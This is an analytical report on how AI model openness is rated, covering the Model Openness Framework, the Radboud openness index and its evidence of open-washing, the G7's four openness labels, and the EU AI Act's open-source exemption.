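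White and colleagues' guidance on components with restrictive licences can be read in two ways. In one place they write that a model with incompatible licences cannot have a class, and that a developer may remove a component and accept a lower class. Elsewhere they tell developers to leave such a component out of the configuration file. Suppose a developer has everything for Class III and adds evaluation code that only non-commercial users may run. On the first reading, the developer would have to withdraw the code to get into Class III, and outsiders would end up with less. The second reading is more sensible because the code doesn't count towards the class but stays available to those who can use it.

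### The Model Openness Tool

Developers can work out a model's class by hand or use the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a free website. The tool presents 16 questions about a model and classifies the answers as 1, 2 or 3, according to the *Model Openness Framework (MOF)* from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for artificial intelligence. Class I is the highest, so 1 is the best result, which could mislead anyone who copies the numbers into a scale where higher numbers are better.

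For each component, the user picks a licence from a menu or leaves the field empty. The tool treats components with empty fields as unreleased. It then produces a page showing which components have a valid licence, which have an invalid one and which are unreleased. A developer can copy a badge from this page into the model's documentation and add the model to a public catalogue.

The tool's documentation, *Model Openness Tool*, describes it as a platform where model producers assess their own models. Others can also use it to evaluate models, but no central authority classifies them. White and colleagues rely on developers to be honest, on the risk of reputational damage to deter false claims, and on the public to spot errors and file disputes.

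The harm from self-reporting depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its training code by looking for it. Licences are harder to check, because the developer may not have had the right to grant the licence it lists. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) lists "license-switching" among the field's problems. If a developer has relabelled a restricted model as Apache 2.0 and picks that licence from the menu, the tool will list the weights as having a valid licence, and the badge will show the same error. A tool meant to fight open-washing could therefore support it, unless someone who knows the original licence files a dispute.

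Self-reporting also affects which models appear in the catalogue. Developers have more reason to submit models that rate well, so the share of Class I models in the catalogue would be a poor estimate of their share among all models. A model's absence from the catalogue doesn't indicate how open the model is.

Even so, a self-reported class is more useful than a developer's claim to be "open source", because the developer has to make a separate claim about each component. The configuration file gives the location of each component and its licence, so an outsider can check each claim and show which are false. A rater can use the catalogue as a list of claims to verify, starting with the licences of models adapted from another developer's model.

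### What a class leaves out

White and colleagues acknowledge that a simple classification may not capture every nuance, and the cumulative classes lose a good deal of detail. If a developer adds training data and intermediate checkpoints to a Class III release, but not the evaluation code, the release stays in Class III, even though researchers could now study how the model learned from its data, which they could not do with an ordinary Class III model. Osborne notes that few developers release much beyond the weights, so a rating based only on the classes would put many different releases at the bottom of the scale or outside it.

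White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because developers can see from a class which components to publish next. That is a good reason to use classes to guide developers, but it is less persuasive for raters, who want to know what a developer has already released. An index that gives points for each released component may work better for them. The MOT's component page preserves most of the detail that the class leaves out, so a rater who uses the MOF should record both the page and the class.

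The MOF also checks that a component is present without assessing its quality. A model card "should" cover risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but a card without them still counts. The evaluation results can cover anything from accuracy to toxicity, so a developer could meet the requirement with scores in mathematics and coding alone. A data card with a few summary statistics counts as much as one with a detailed history of every source.

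White and colleagues write that the MOF also does not fully fit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Developers of newer reasoning models such as R1 rely heavily on this method. The required training code includes any reinforcement-learning code, but the table has no separate entry for the tasks and reward systems used to train the model, so a rater may not notice when they are missing.

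The framework excludes AI safety, security, privacy and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which White and colleagues think other methods handle better. A developer can therefore reach Class I without running any safety tests. The higher classes can still give a safety rater useful evidence. Class II requires the code for fine-tuning and any other later training that changes the weights, and Class I also requires the data used in that training. With both the code and the data, outsiders can examine how a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, instead of relying on the model card's account.

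## The Radboud openness index and its evidence of open-washing

A points scale can distinguish between releases that all fail the OSAID or all fall in the MOF's lowest class. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse have run one at Radboud University in the Netherlands since July 2023, when they launched Opening Up ChatGPT, a public leaderboard of chatbot models whose makers described them as open. Their 2024 paper, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, gives the fullest account of the method and applies it to 46 systems. They wrote it while the EU was preparing to exempt some open-source models from documentation duties.

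Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness is composite, because a model has many parts, and graded, because a developer can release each part fully, partly or not at all. They compare openness to press freedom, which depends on a country's laws, politics and culture, and contrast it with temperature.

They mainly object to letting a licence alone decide whether a model counts as open. A developer could then put an approved licence on the weights, the part that outsiders find hardest to interpret, and get the benefits of open source while withholding everything else. They point to fair trade coffee, a grassroots label that Starbucks and Nestlé adopted and, according to sociological research they cite, made less strict.

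### Fourteen marks and a total

An assessor looks only at what the developer has published. The assessor gives each of 14 dimensions 1 point if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and links to the evidence. Data and weights each appear twice, once for the base model from the first stage of training and once for the version later tuned to follow instructions.

The table gives the requirement for a full mark and the marks for Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from the French company Mistral AI.

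| Group | Dimension | Requirement for a full mark | Mistral 7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | All code for data processing and training | 0.5 |
| Availability | Base model data | All training data open for inspection | 0 |
| Availability | Base model weights | Weights shared and training procedure open | 1 |
| Availability | Instruction-tuning data | All tuning data open for inspection | 0 |
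| Availability | Instruction-tuned weights | Final weights fully open | 0.5 |
| Documentation | Code documentation | Comprehensive, for every component | 0 |
| Documentation | Architecture | System and training setup fully documented | 0.5 |
| Documentation | Preprint | Archived paper covering all parts of the system | 0.5 |
| Documentation | Peer-reviewed paper | Published paper covering all parts | 0 |
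| Documentation | Model card | Comprehensive | 0 |
| Documentation | Datasheet | Comprehensive account of data collection and curation | 0 |
| Access | Package | Versioned release in a software repository | 0.5 |
| Access | API | Unrestricted access | 1 |
| Access | Licence | Whole system under an OSI-approved or responsible-AI licence | 1 |
| | **Total** | | **5.5 of 14** |

Mistral earned 2.5 of the 3 points for access but only 2 of the 5 for availability and 1 of the 6 for documentation. OLMo did far better, with 12 dimensions open and one partly open, according to *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of the survey from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That makes 12.5 points. OLMo earned nothing for the remaining dimension, a peer-reviewed paper.

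Image generators usually have no instruction-tuning stage, so the index replaces the tuning data and tuned weights with two other dimensions, which cover watermarks that identify a picture as synthetic and filters that block certain requests. It scores both on documentation. A developer gets the full point for clearly stating that its system has no watermark, and nothing for adding one without disclosing it. A safety rater who read these scores as evidence of safeguards would credit some systems with safeguards they lack and overlook safeguards in others.

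### The 2024 survey

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for systems whose makers called them "open source" or "open", and chose both well-known models and work by small teams. They assessed 40 text generators and 6 image generators, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed systems for comparison.

OLMo, BloomZ (the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM) and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond downloadable weights, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Dingemanse told *Nature* that he was surprised to find "small players, with relatively few resources" making the most effort (Gibney, 2024, *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open*).

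The number of developers that withheld their training data is less exact than the ranking suggests. According to the paper, most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their data, which implies at least 11 of the 40. Gibney reports that the researchers put the figure at around half of all the models.

Developers also published fewer scientific papers, and peer-reviewed ones had almost disappeared. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe "release by blogpost", in which a company announces an open model with a table of favourable test scores but no paper that outsiders could check. The Technology Innovation Institute introduced a Falcon model as the "top-ranked open-source AI model" in this way, and Alibaba announced that it was open-sourcing its Qwen series.

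Withholding training data limits what outsiders can verify about a model. Dingemanse gives the example of a model that passes an exam, which may be no achievement if the training data contained many examples of the test. But Gibney goes too far in writing that researchers cannot inspect or customise an open-weight model. They can do a good deal of both with the weights alone.

Stable Diffusion was much more open than the other image generators. Its training data was public, so researchers could audit it, and they found misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes. A developer who had kept the same data secret would have avoided that criticism. This gives developers one reason for withholding data that is unrelated to protecting users.

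Google and Microsoft both told *Nature* that they chose their words precisely. Google's spokesperson pointed out that the company called its Gemma model "open" and not "open source". This is a fair objection to treating every low score as open-washing, because Gemma's weights were available and "open" has no agreed meaning that would require more. The objection does not apply to Mistral, whose website at the time claimed "the best open source models".

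### The European Open Source AI Index

In February 2025 the two researchers replaced the leaderboard with the European Open Source AI Index, a searchable database that also covers code, video and audio models. Under the rules in the index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, a system qualifies if its maker describes or markets it as open. The team normally assesses the largest and most recent model in a family, so one entry may not show differences between model sizes.

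By April 2026 the team had dropped two of the 2024 survey's criteria, package and API, leaving 12. The licence rule is also stricter. In 2024 a system under a responsible-AI licence such as OpenRAIL could earn a full point. The database now requires OSI-approved licences for the whole project, including the data sources and training code, and gives only partial credit when they cover the weights alone. Mistral 7B, with its Apache 2.0 weights, would therefore no longer earn a full point, and BloomZ cannot earn one because its weights have use restrictions.

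The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems on 27 August 2026. The table shows the top and bottom of the list and some well-known models in between.

| Place | System | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience |
| 4 | OLMo | Allen Institute for AI |
| 5 | SmolLM | Hugging Face |
| 61 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
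| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| 82 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI |
| 121 | Command A | Cohere |
| 122 | Grok 2 | xAI |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

A system's exact rank matters less than the broad band it falls in. Long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many systems have the same score. The list also lags behind releases. In August it still had Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, although their developers had released Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 in April.

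BLOOMZ ranks third in the index, although BLOOM failed the OSAID exercise, because the index deducts at most one point for its use restriction. By contrast, LLM360's CrystalCoder passed the OSAID exercise, in which LLM360 certified its own models, but the index ranks an LLM360 system called Crystal 111th. If these are the same model, as seems likely, either LLM360 rated its own model too generously or the Radboud team missed some of the model's documentation.

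### Lumo and Mistral 3

Proton, a European company known for private email, released an AI assistant called Lumo in July 2025 and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) called it the least open "open" assistant the team had ever added to its index. He found no weights, training data or technical documentation, and Proton had not made clear which models Lumo ran on.

Proton replied that Lumo was a service built on open models, not a model itself. Its privacy policy listed four models, including a version of OLMo and two from Mistral. Dingemanse kept the verdict. The only open code he could find was for the mobile and web apps, and he compared Proton's claim to calling Windows open source because Microsoft has published the code of one of its tools. Proton had also not released Lumo's system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or the method for choosing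 which model answers a question.

He was right about the claim, because open code for an app does not let anyone verify how an assistant handles a request once it leaves the phone. The score is harder to defend, because the criteria were written for models. Proton had no base model of its own to withhold, and outsiders can download the weights of models it named. Dingemanse acknowledged that Lumo might not be "enough of a unified system" to belong in the index. Lumo still ranked last almost a year later, in August 2026, and readers who see only the ranking would not know about this dispute.

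In December 2025, Mistral released the Mistral 3 family, including Mistral Large 3, with weights under Apache 2.0. Liesenfeld (2025) objected the same day that Mistral had kept the training data secret. He accused the company of open-washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open source", and thought the attention it received would harm more open projects such as Apertus.

According to the April 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, both sets of weights were available, as was a model card that was mainly about running the model. The team found no training data, training code, preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet. Under the index's definitions, the release scores about 3 points out of 12, with two for the weights and half a point each for the licence and the model card.

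The accusation about labelling is less clear. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* page accurately describes the large model as "Open-weight", and Dingemanse had written in August that Mistral had retreated from "open source" to that term. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page on which Mistral still refers to its "Open-Source models" while explaining that it keeps their training data and some of their code proprietary. Some of the confusion came from the press, whose mislabelling can benefit a developer even when its own product page is accurate. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* called the model "fully open source" because of its licence.

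### Problems with the total

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weight the 14 dimensions equally for simplicity and transparency. A packaged download therefore counts as much as all of the base model's training data. They suggest giving more weight to training data or instruction tuning where those matter most.

A high total score can therefore hide a decisive gap. In the leaderboard's final version, OpenChat 3.5 and Open Assistant both had 9.5 points. Open Assistant had open training data for both stages, but no peer-reviewed paper, model card or datasheet. OpenChat had a peer-reviewed paper and a packaged release, but its training data was closed at both stages. Someone checking whether a model was trained on stolen or abusive material could investigate Open Assistant but would make almost no progress with OpenChat.

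Dropping the package and API criteria reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A developer who withholds all training data and the datasheet loses three points, plus half a point on the licence, which must also cover the data. The developer can still score up to 8.5 of the 12 points, or slightly less if its papers get partial marks for leaving the data out. A rater who cares about scrutiny should set a minimum for the data criteria, or at least publish the model's row of scores next to the total.

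Some of the dimensions also overlap. A developer who publishes no code loses the point for code and usually the point for documenting it. A developer who releases both the base and tuned weights gets two points for what many users would consider a single act.

The half point covers a wide range. A developer that publishes one training dataset out of twenty gets the same 0.5 for training data as one that publishes nineteen. Anyone can propose a mark, and an expert reviews it before publication, but the 2024 paper does not report how often two reviewers would agree. Marks did not always follow the definitions either. A full mark for base weights required an open training procedure as well as shared weights, yet Mistral 7B got the full mark with its training data closed and its code only partly open. Applying the definition strictly would have lowered its total to 5. The current definition requires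 only that the weights be available.

Full marks for data also need to be read carefully. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that even the most open models in the 2024 survey came with descriptions of their data instead of the data itself, and that on this point they were "only scraping the surface". A tick in the data column could therefore mean roughly what the OSAID calls data information. The current European Open Source AI Index is better in at least one case, since its *OLMo* entry links directly to the datasets for both stages of training.

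Linked evidence also lets outsiders find the team's mistakes. An early version of the Mistral Large 3 entry relied largely on material about Mistral 7B, a much older model, including its preprint and code. The entry therefore credited the new model with documentation that the team later reported it could not find. The April 2026 version corrected this, but its model card link led to a model from MiniMax, a different company. These errors do not change the finding that Mistral withheld its data, but they suggest that a small team has trouble checking more than 100 systems and that a rater should open the links before relying on a mark.

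Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that a composite score leaves lobbyists no single clause to weaken. That is true of the marks themselves, but a lawmaker who uses the total to grant an exemption still has to choose weights and a cut-off, and companies can lobby over those. The researchers expect companies to argue for giving the most weight to whatever is easiest to release, and they call their comparison of scoring methods "a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them".

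### Two other points scales

MusGO, a framework from Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues, adapts the Radboud method to 16 music-generating models. They asked music-technology researchers which features mattered. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report in *MusGO* that the researchers considered code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a package. MusGO therefore separates essential features from desirable ones. This partly answers the objection to scoring all features equally, because a developer cannot make up for missing code by offering a convenient download. However, these preferences come from one research community, and a copyright lawyer might well put training data first.

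Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its own Openness Index on 1 December 2025. The Artificial Analysis specification has six components worth up to 3 points each. Scores for data are averages over the two stages of training, and the company scales the total of 18 to 100. Its example marks reproduce two of the published scores:

| Component | OLMo 3 | NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 9B v2 |
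|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 2 |
| Disclosure and sharing of data | 3 | 2 |
| Licence for data | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of training method | 3 | 3 |
| Training code and its licence | 3 | 1 |
| **Total out of 18** | **16** | **12** |
| **Score out of 100** | **89** | **67** |

OLMo 3 loses its two points because people who reuse its data must credit the source. Releasing only the weights, under an MIT licence, would get 6 of 18, or 33. The four-step scale is finer than Radboud's and counts licences for weights and data separately, but it has the same weakness. A developer who opened everything except the training data would score 67, the same as NVIDIA, which released more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of its data.

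Artificial Analysis also scores closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 2 of the 3 points for access because its API shows users everything the model generates. Artificial Analysis does not treat a higher score as better in every case, since safety, competition or regulation may justify withholding something. A safety rater would have to decide which of those reasons to accept before adding such a score to a grade.

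### How common open-washing is

The 2024 survey is good evidence that open-washing happened, including at some of the largest companies. It cannot show how common open-washing is among AI models in general, because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse only looked at systems whose makers described them as open. They deliberately included both famous and little-known models rather than sampling at random, and a different mixture would have produced different proportions.

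The systems were not independent either. Many small developers had built on models from Meta or Mistral whose training data was undisclosed, so one company's decision to withhold data could lower the scores of several systems. Each system also counted once, regardless of how many users it had.

The rate of open-washing also depends on the standard for openness. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse show that almost half of the text generators count as open if available weights are enough, but only a handful do if the test is openness about instruction tuning. The share of false claims in the same sample could be about half or nearly all, depending on the test. Their finding that roughly a third released weights and little else is the most useful figure, though it mixes developers who claimed "open source" with those who claimed only "open".

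The later index has the same limits, but it shows that secrecy about data extends beyond the lowest-ranked models. OpenAI's gpt-oss ranks 61st of 123, and Artificial Analysis gives it zero for disclosing data from either stage of training. OpenAI accurately describes it as open-weight. To measure open-washing, researchers would have to sample releases regardless of how developers describe them, record each developer's exact words, and compare those words with the components and the licence.

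## The G7's four labels for open AI

That comparison would be easier if developers described their releases in agreed terms. The G7 (2026) proposed four labels in its *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which its digital and technology ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May. The G7 is a forum of seven large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ministers call the Vision a "non-binding reference", and it does not change existing laws or agreements. They encourage G7 members to adopt the labels and hope that clearer language will discourage open-washing, but they did not set up a body to check whether developers choose the right label.

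According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff spent three months helping to draft the Vision and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented the work to the G7 ministers, who welcomed the OSI's "valuable contribution" in a declaration that same day. The labels extend the OSAID more than they compete with it, adding one step above it and two below.

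### What each label requires

The G7 ministers treat openness as a spectrum that depends on at least five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. Their minimum rule is that anyone who describes an AI as "open" should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. This rule would help even if nobody adopted the labels. To follow it, a developer would have to announce, for example, "weights and inference code under Apache 2.0", not just "an open model". Readers would still have to work out what was missing, because the rule doesn't require developers to list what they haven't released.

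| Label | Weights | Deployment code | Training code | Training data | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | Required | Required in full | None allowed |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | Required | Required, except data that is legally or technically impossible to share | None allowed |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | None allowed |
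| Weights Available AI | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | Present, such as commercial, geographical or use-case limits |

All four labels also require the developer to release the AI for free. Deployment code is the code needed to run the model or make it work with standard software for doing so, so most usable releases will include it. Training code is a more demanding requirement because it includes the code for processing and filtering the data, all the training settings, and the validation and testing code.

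The labels are much coarser than the MOF's 17 components, and none of them requires a model card, a data card or evaluation results. Under them, DeepSeek-R1 is clearly Open Weights AI, although its MOF class depends on whether its documents count as a data card.

The G7's spectrum is less gradual than it sounds, because a model with use restrictions gets the lowest label however much its developer releases. BLOOM has such restrictions, so it gets the same label as Llama 2, even though BLOOM's makers released every component. The Radboud team, by contrast, ranked BLOOMZ third of 123 systems.

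### A narrower exception for withheld data

The Open Source AI label broadly follows the OSAID except on training data. The OSAID lets a developer provide data information instead of the data. The G7 label requires the data itself unless sharing it is "legally or technically impossible". In that case, the developer must provide data information about whatever is missing. If a company chooses to keep its own dataset private, which the OSAID's wording seems to permit, its model would be labelled Open Weights AI instead. A hospital's model trained on patient records that it cannot lawfully publish could qualify as open source under both definitions.

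The OSI thus helped governments adopt a limit that it states in its FAQ but not in its own definition.

The G7's definition of Open Source AI is unclear about training data, though. The OSI reads it as letting developers withhold the data only when sharing it is impossible, which fits the text better than treating the data as optional. The phrase "possibly full training data" would on its own make the data optional, and RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* summarises the label as one that may or may not include it. But if the data were optional, the ministers would have had no reason to add an exception for data that is impossible to share.

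The ministers also did not define "impossible". A developer who trains on a publisher's archive under a contract that forbids redistribution cannot lawfully share the archive, but they chose to sign that contract. "Technically impossible" might cover a dataset that is too large to host, or only one that no longer exists.

The glossary describes data information much as the OSAID does, but it lists what the description "must should include". That wording looks like a leftover from the negotiations and makes it unclear whether the list is compulsory. Unlike the OSAID, the G7 does not require a developer who publishes all the data to describe it too.

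### RedMonk's count

Soon after the Paris meeting, RedMonk applied the labels to 68 models it was already tracking. It counted 28 as closed. Of the other 40, 20 were Open Weights AI because they had OSI-approved licences, and 20 were Weights Available AI because they had other licences. None qualified for either of the top two labels.

Some developers had released more than their label suggested. RedMonk noted that IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods, that Meta had released scripts for fine-tuning Llama, and that DeepSeek had released some of its reinforcement-learning code. These releases did not change their labels because none had published the full training code.

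RedMonk found no models that qualified for the upper labels, partly because of how it chose its sample. The sample came from RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a study of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones on well-known benchmarks. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, whose makers provide data, code and weights, because it did not consider them competitive. Its count is good evidence that leading developers do not release enough to qualify for the upper labels, but it does not show that no developer does.

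The even split between the lower labels probably depends less on that choice. The Open Source Initiative found the same proportion of approved licences among the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report, though the two samples may well overlap.

### Whether "open weights" becomes the working term

RedMonk concluded that the G7 had in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights". It argued that a definition matters little if no major competitive model can meet it, so "open weights" becomes the standard term by default, at least until open-source models become more competitive. RedMonk thought this might be the best possible outcome, because companies could take credit for openness under a separate name and "open source" would keep its meaning for software.

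A definition that no leading model meets is still useful, because people need it to show that a company's claim to be "open source" is false. RedMonk's argument leaves this out. The ministers also kept "open source" in two of their four labels.

However, the conclusion has held up fairly well as a prediction about vocabulary. In July 2026 technology companies published an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, gives the letter's title as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by the end of the week the letter was published.

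Many people use "open-weight" more broadly than the G7, which requires an open-source licence for Open Weights AI. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026), a study of AI use in science, counts any model whose weights people can download or run locally, whatever the licence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also defines the term by whether the weights are publicly available for download. Llama is an open-weight model by either definition, but only Weights Available AI under the G7's.

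RedMonk and the G7 use "open weights" differently. In May 2026, RedMonk used "open weight" for models with restricted licences, such as Llama, and "fully open" for models with OSI-approved licences. The G7 calls the latter group Open Weights AI. By September, RedMonk described the licence of Moonshot's Kimi K2 as "open weights" but not open source, despite its MIT branding. Under the G7's typology, a licence with use restrictions would make K2 Weights Available AI. A rater who reads "open weights" in an announcement therefore has to check the licence.

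The rater also has to check each model separately, because models that share a name can get different labels. RedMonk reports that Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under an Apache licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The smaller model would be Open Weights AI and the larger one Weights Available AI.

New licences are also hard to label. By September, 19 NVIDIA models were under OpenMDW, which the OSI was still reviewing. Under RedMonk's method, which sorts models by OSI approval, they would be Weights Available AI. But the G7 defines an open-source licence by the freedoms it grants and refers to the OSI and GNU lists only for examples, so NVIDIA could argue for the higher label without waiting for approval.

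### Mozilla's alternative: describe each component

In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, promoted a framework that has no labels. *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, a post by Mark Surman, says people should describe how open each part of a system is, including its data, code, weights and documentation. They can then decide case by case how much openness is appropriate. The underlying paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, by François and colleagues including Surman, deliberately gives no definitive list of requirements. It grew out of a February 2024 workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia, and Columbia IGP names the OSI among the organisations whose people contributed.

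Mozilla's component-by-component description works better than the G7's labels for a release like BLOOM. It would show that the weights, code and data are all available and that the licence restricts their use, while the label "Weights Available AI" shows only that the weights are available with restrictions. But anyone who needs a yes or no, such as a lawmaker writing an exemption, still has to set a threshold, which reopens the dispute over definitions.

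The two approaches are compatible. The G7's minimum rule already calls for developers to list the available components and any restrictions, so they could publish that list beside the label and add the documentation that Mozilla includes.

Surman also argues, as Basdevant and colleagues did, that safety depends on the whole system, not only the model. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a rater still has to consider how it behaves without the developer's safeguards.

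### Risk in the G7 text

The ministers praise the economic benefits of openness and discuss its dangers only briefly. They acknowledge that people should assess openness in light of "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks". A dual-use ability can serve good or harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. The ministers also call for future work on the risks of "AI that is not fully open", such as malicious use and problems of accountability and oversight.

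That phrase is odd in a passage about malicious use. Taken literally, it covers closed models and most open-weight ones but excludes OLMo, even though OLMo's developer cannot recall its weights either. Publishing the training data does not make a model harder to misuse. The phrase makes more sense for accountability, because outsiders can investigate a model more thoroughly when they have its data and training code.

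In their declaration, the ministers discuss openness under economic growth and mention managing possible risks only in passing. They discuss misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities under a separate heading, "Promoting Secure AI", but don't consider whether releasing weights makes such misuse easier.

The labels do not indicate whether a model is safe, because none of the four definitions mentions a model's abilities, the developer's safety tests or any safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it under Apache 2.0, but a developer who did no testing could use the same licence and get the same label, Open Weights AI.

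A higher label does not mean a safer model either, and the ministers do not suggest that it does. A licence that forbids harmful uses puts a model in the lowest category, as does a licence that only keeps out large competitors. A safety rater who uses the labels should therefore record the purpose of each restriction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a better starting point for assessing harm. It focuses on open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match those of the best models, and is meant to avoid burdening other open-weight models.

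### Adoption since June 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer was known to have given a release one of the G7's labels, and no rater was known to have used them in a score. RedMonk's count remains the clearest attempt to apply them. TechTarget presented the typology alongside the OSAID in its guide to AI licensing. OpenUK expects work on definitions to continue into 2027, perhaps using component-by-component methods such as the MOF.

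Several groups that could have used the labels kept their own terms. The European Open Source AI Index still presented its own graded scale in late August. The OSI helped draft the G7's typology but did not use it in its August post, which compared open weights with the OSAID. Smith and colleagues published four categories of their own in June, and their "open weights" category depends on the components released and does not require an open-source licence. Their paper appeared too soon after the Paris meeting to count as a rejection of the labels. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is stronger evidence because it dates from November and names only the OSAID and the MOF as recognised approaches to openness.

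Developers have little reason to adopt the labels quickly. The labels bring no official benefit, and a company with a restricted licence would have to call its model "Weights Available" instead of "open". Governments could give developers a reason by using the labels in purchasing rules or legislation. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and could take the work further, but RedMonk reports that in July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones.

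## The EU AI Act: what the open-source label is worth in law

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, exempts developers from some documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose AI model under a free and open-source licence. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes any model that generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs) to train. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that many, so the Act covers quite small models.

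### Which duties the exemption lifts

The European Commission's official text of *Article 53*, as of 27 July 2026, gives developers of general-purpose models four duties but exempts open-source releases from two of them. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, also with an exemption for open-source releases.

| Duty | Provision | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
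|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
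| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 55 | No | No | Yes |

Exempt developers can skip substantial documentation. The file for regulators describes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the results of the developer's tests. The documents for companies that build on the model describe its abilities and limits, where its data came from and how the developer curated that data.

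Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy, which includes finding and respecting notices from rights holders who do not want their work used in training. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Recital 104*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, justifies these duties on the grounds that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

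Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The only explanation in Recital 104 is that transparency and an open-source licence together are not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model. This is easy to justify for the duties in Article 55, because publishing a model's weights does not assess or reduce the harm it could do. It is less obvious why the developer must also write the ordinary documentation, but regulators would probably need it to check the risk assessment.

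Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is a current example. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights. Meta's chief AI officer called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so it almost certainly belongs in the systemic-risk group. If it does, even the most permissive licence would not reduce Meta's paperwork. The exemption matters mainly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

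### What the Commission accepts as open source

The European Commission (2025) set out the details of the test in guidelines it issued shortly before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the developer gets no exemption. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

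- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- extra licensing requirements for anyone whose monthly users exceed a certain number
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. The developer may also verify who its users are, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

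The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission allows no limits on use beyond rules about credit and redistribution. Four paragraphs later, it lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not target particular users. The passage on safety is more specific, so the Commission would probably follow it. BLOOM, which fell short of the OSAID only because its licence forbids some harmful uses, might then count as open source under EU law.

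Charging for the model ends the exemption, and the Commission counts several indirect charges too. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model free to academics but bills companies, requires people to buy support before they get access, or hosts the model only on its own website and earns money there from subscriptions or advertising. It can still sell optional services, including a premium version with more features, if the free model remains fully usable.

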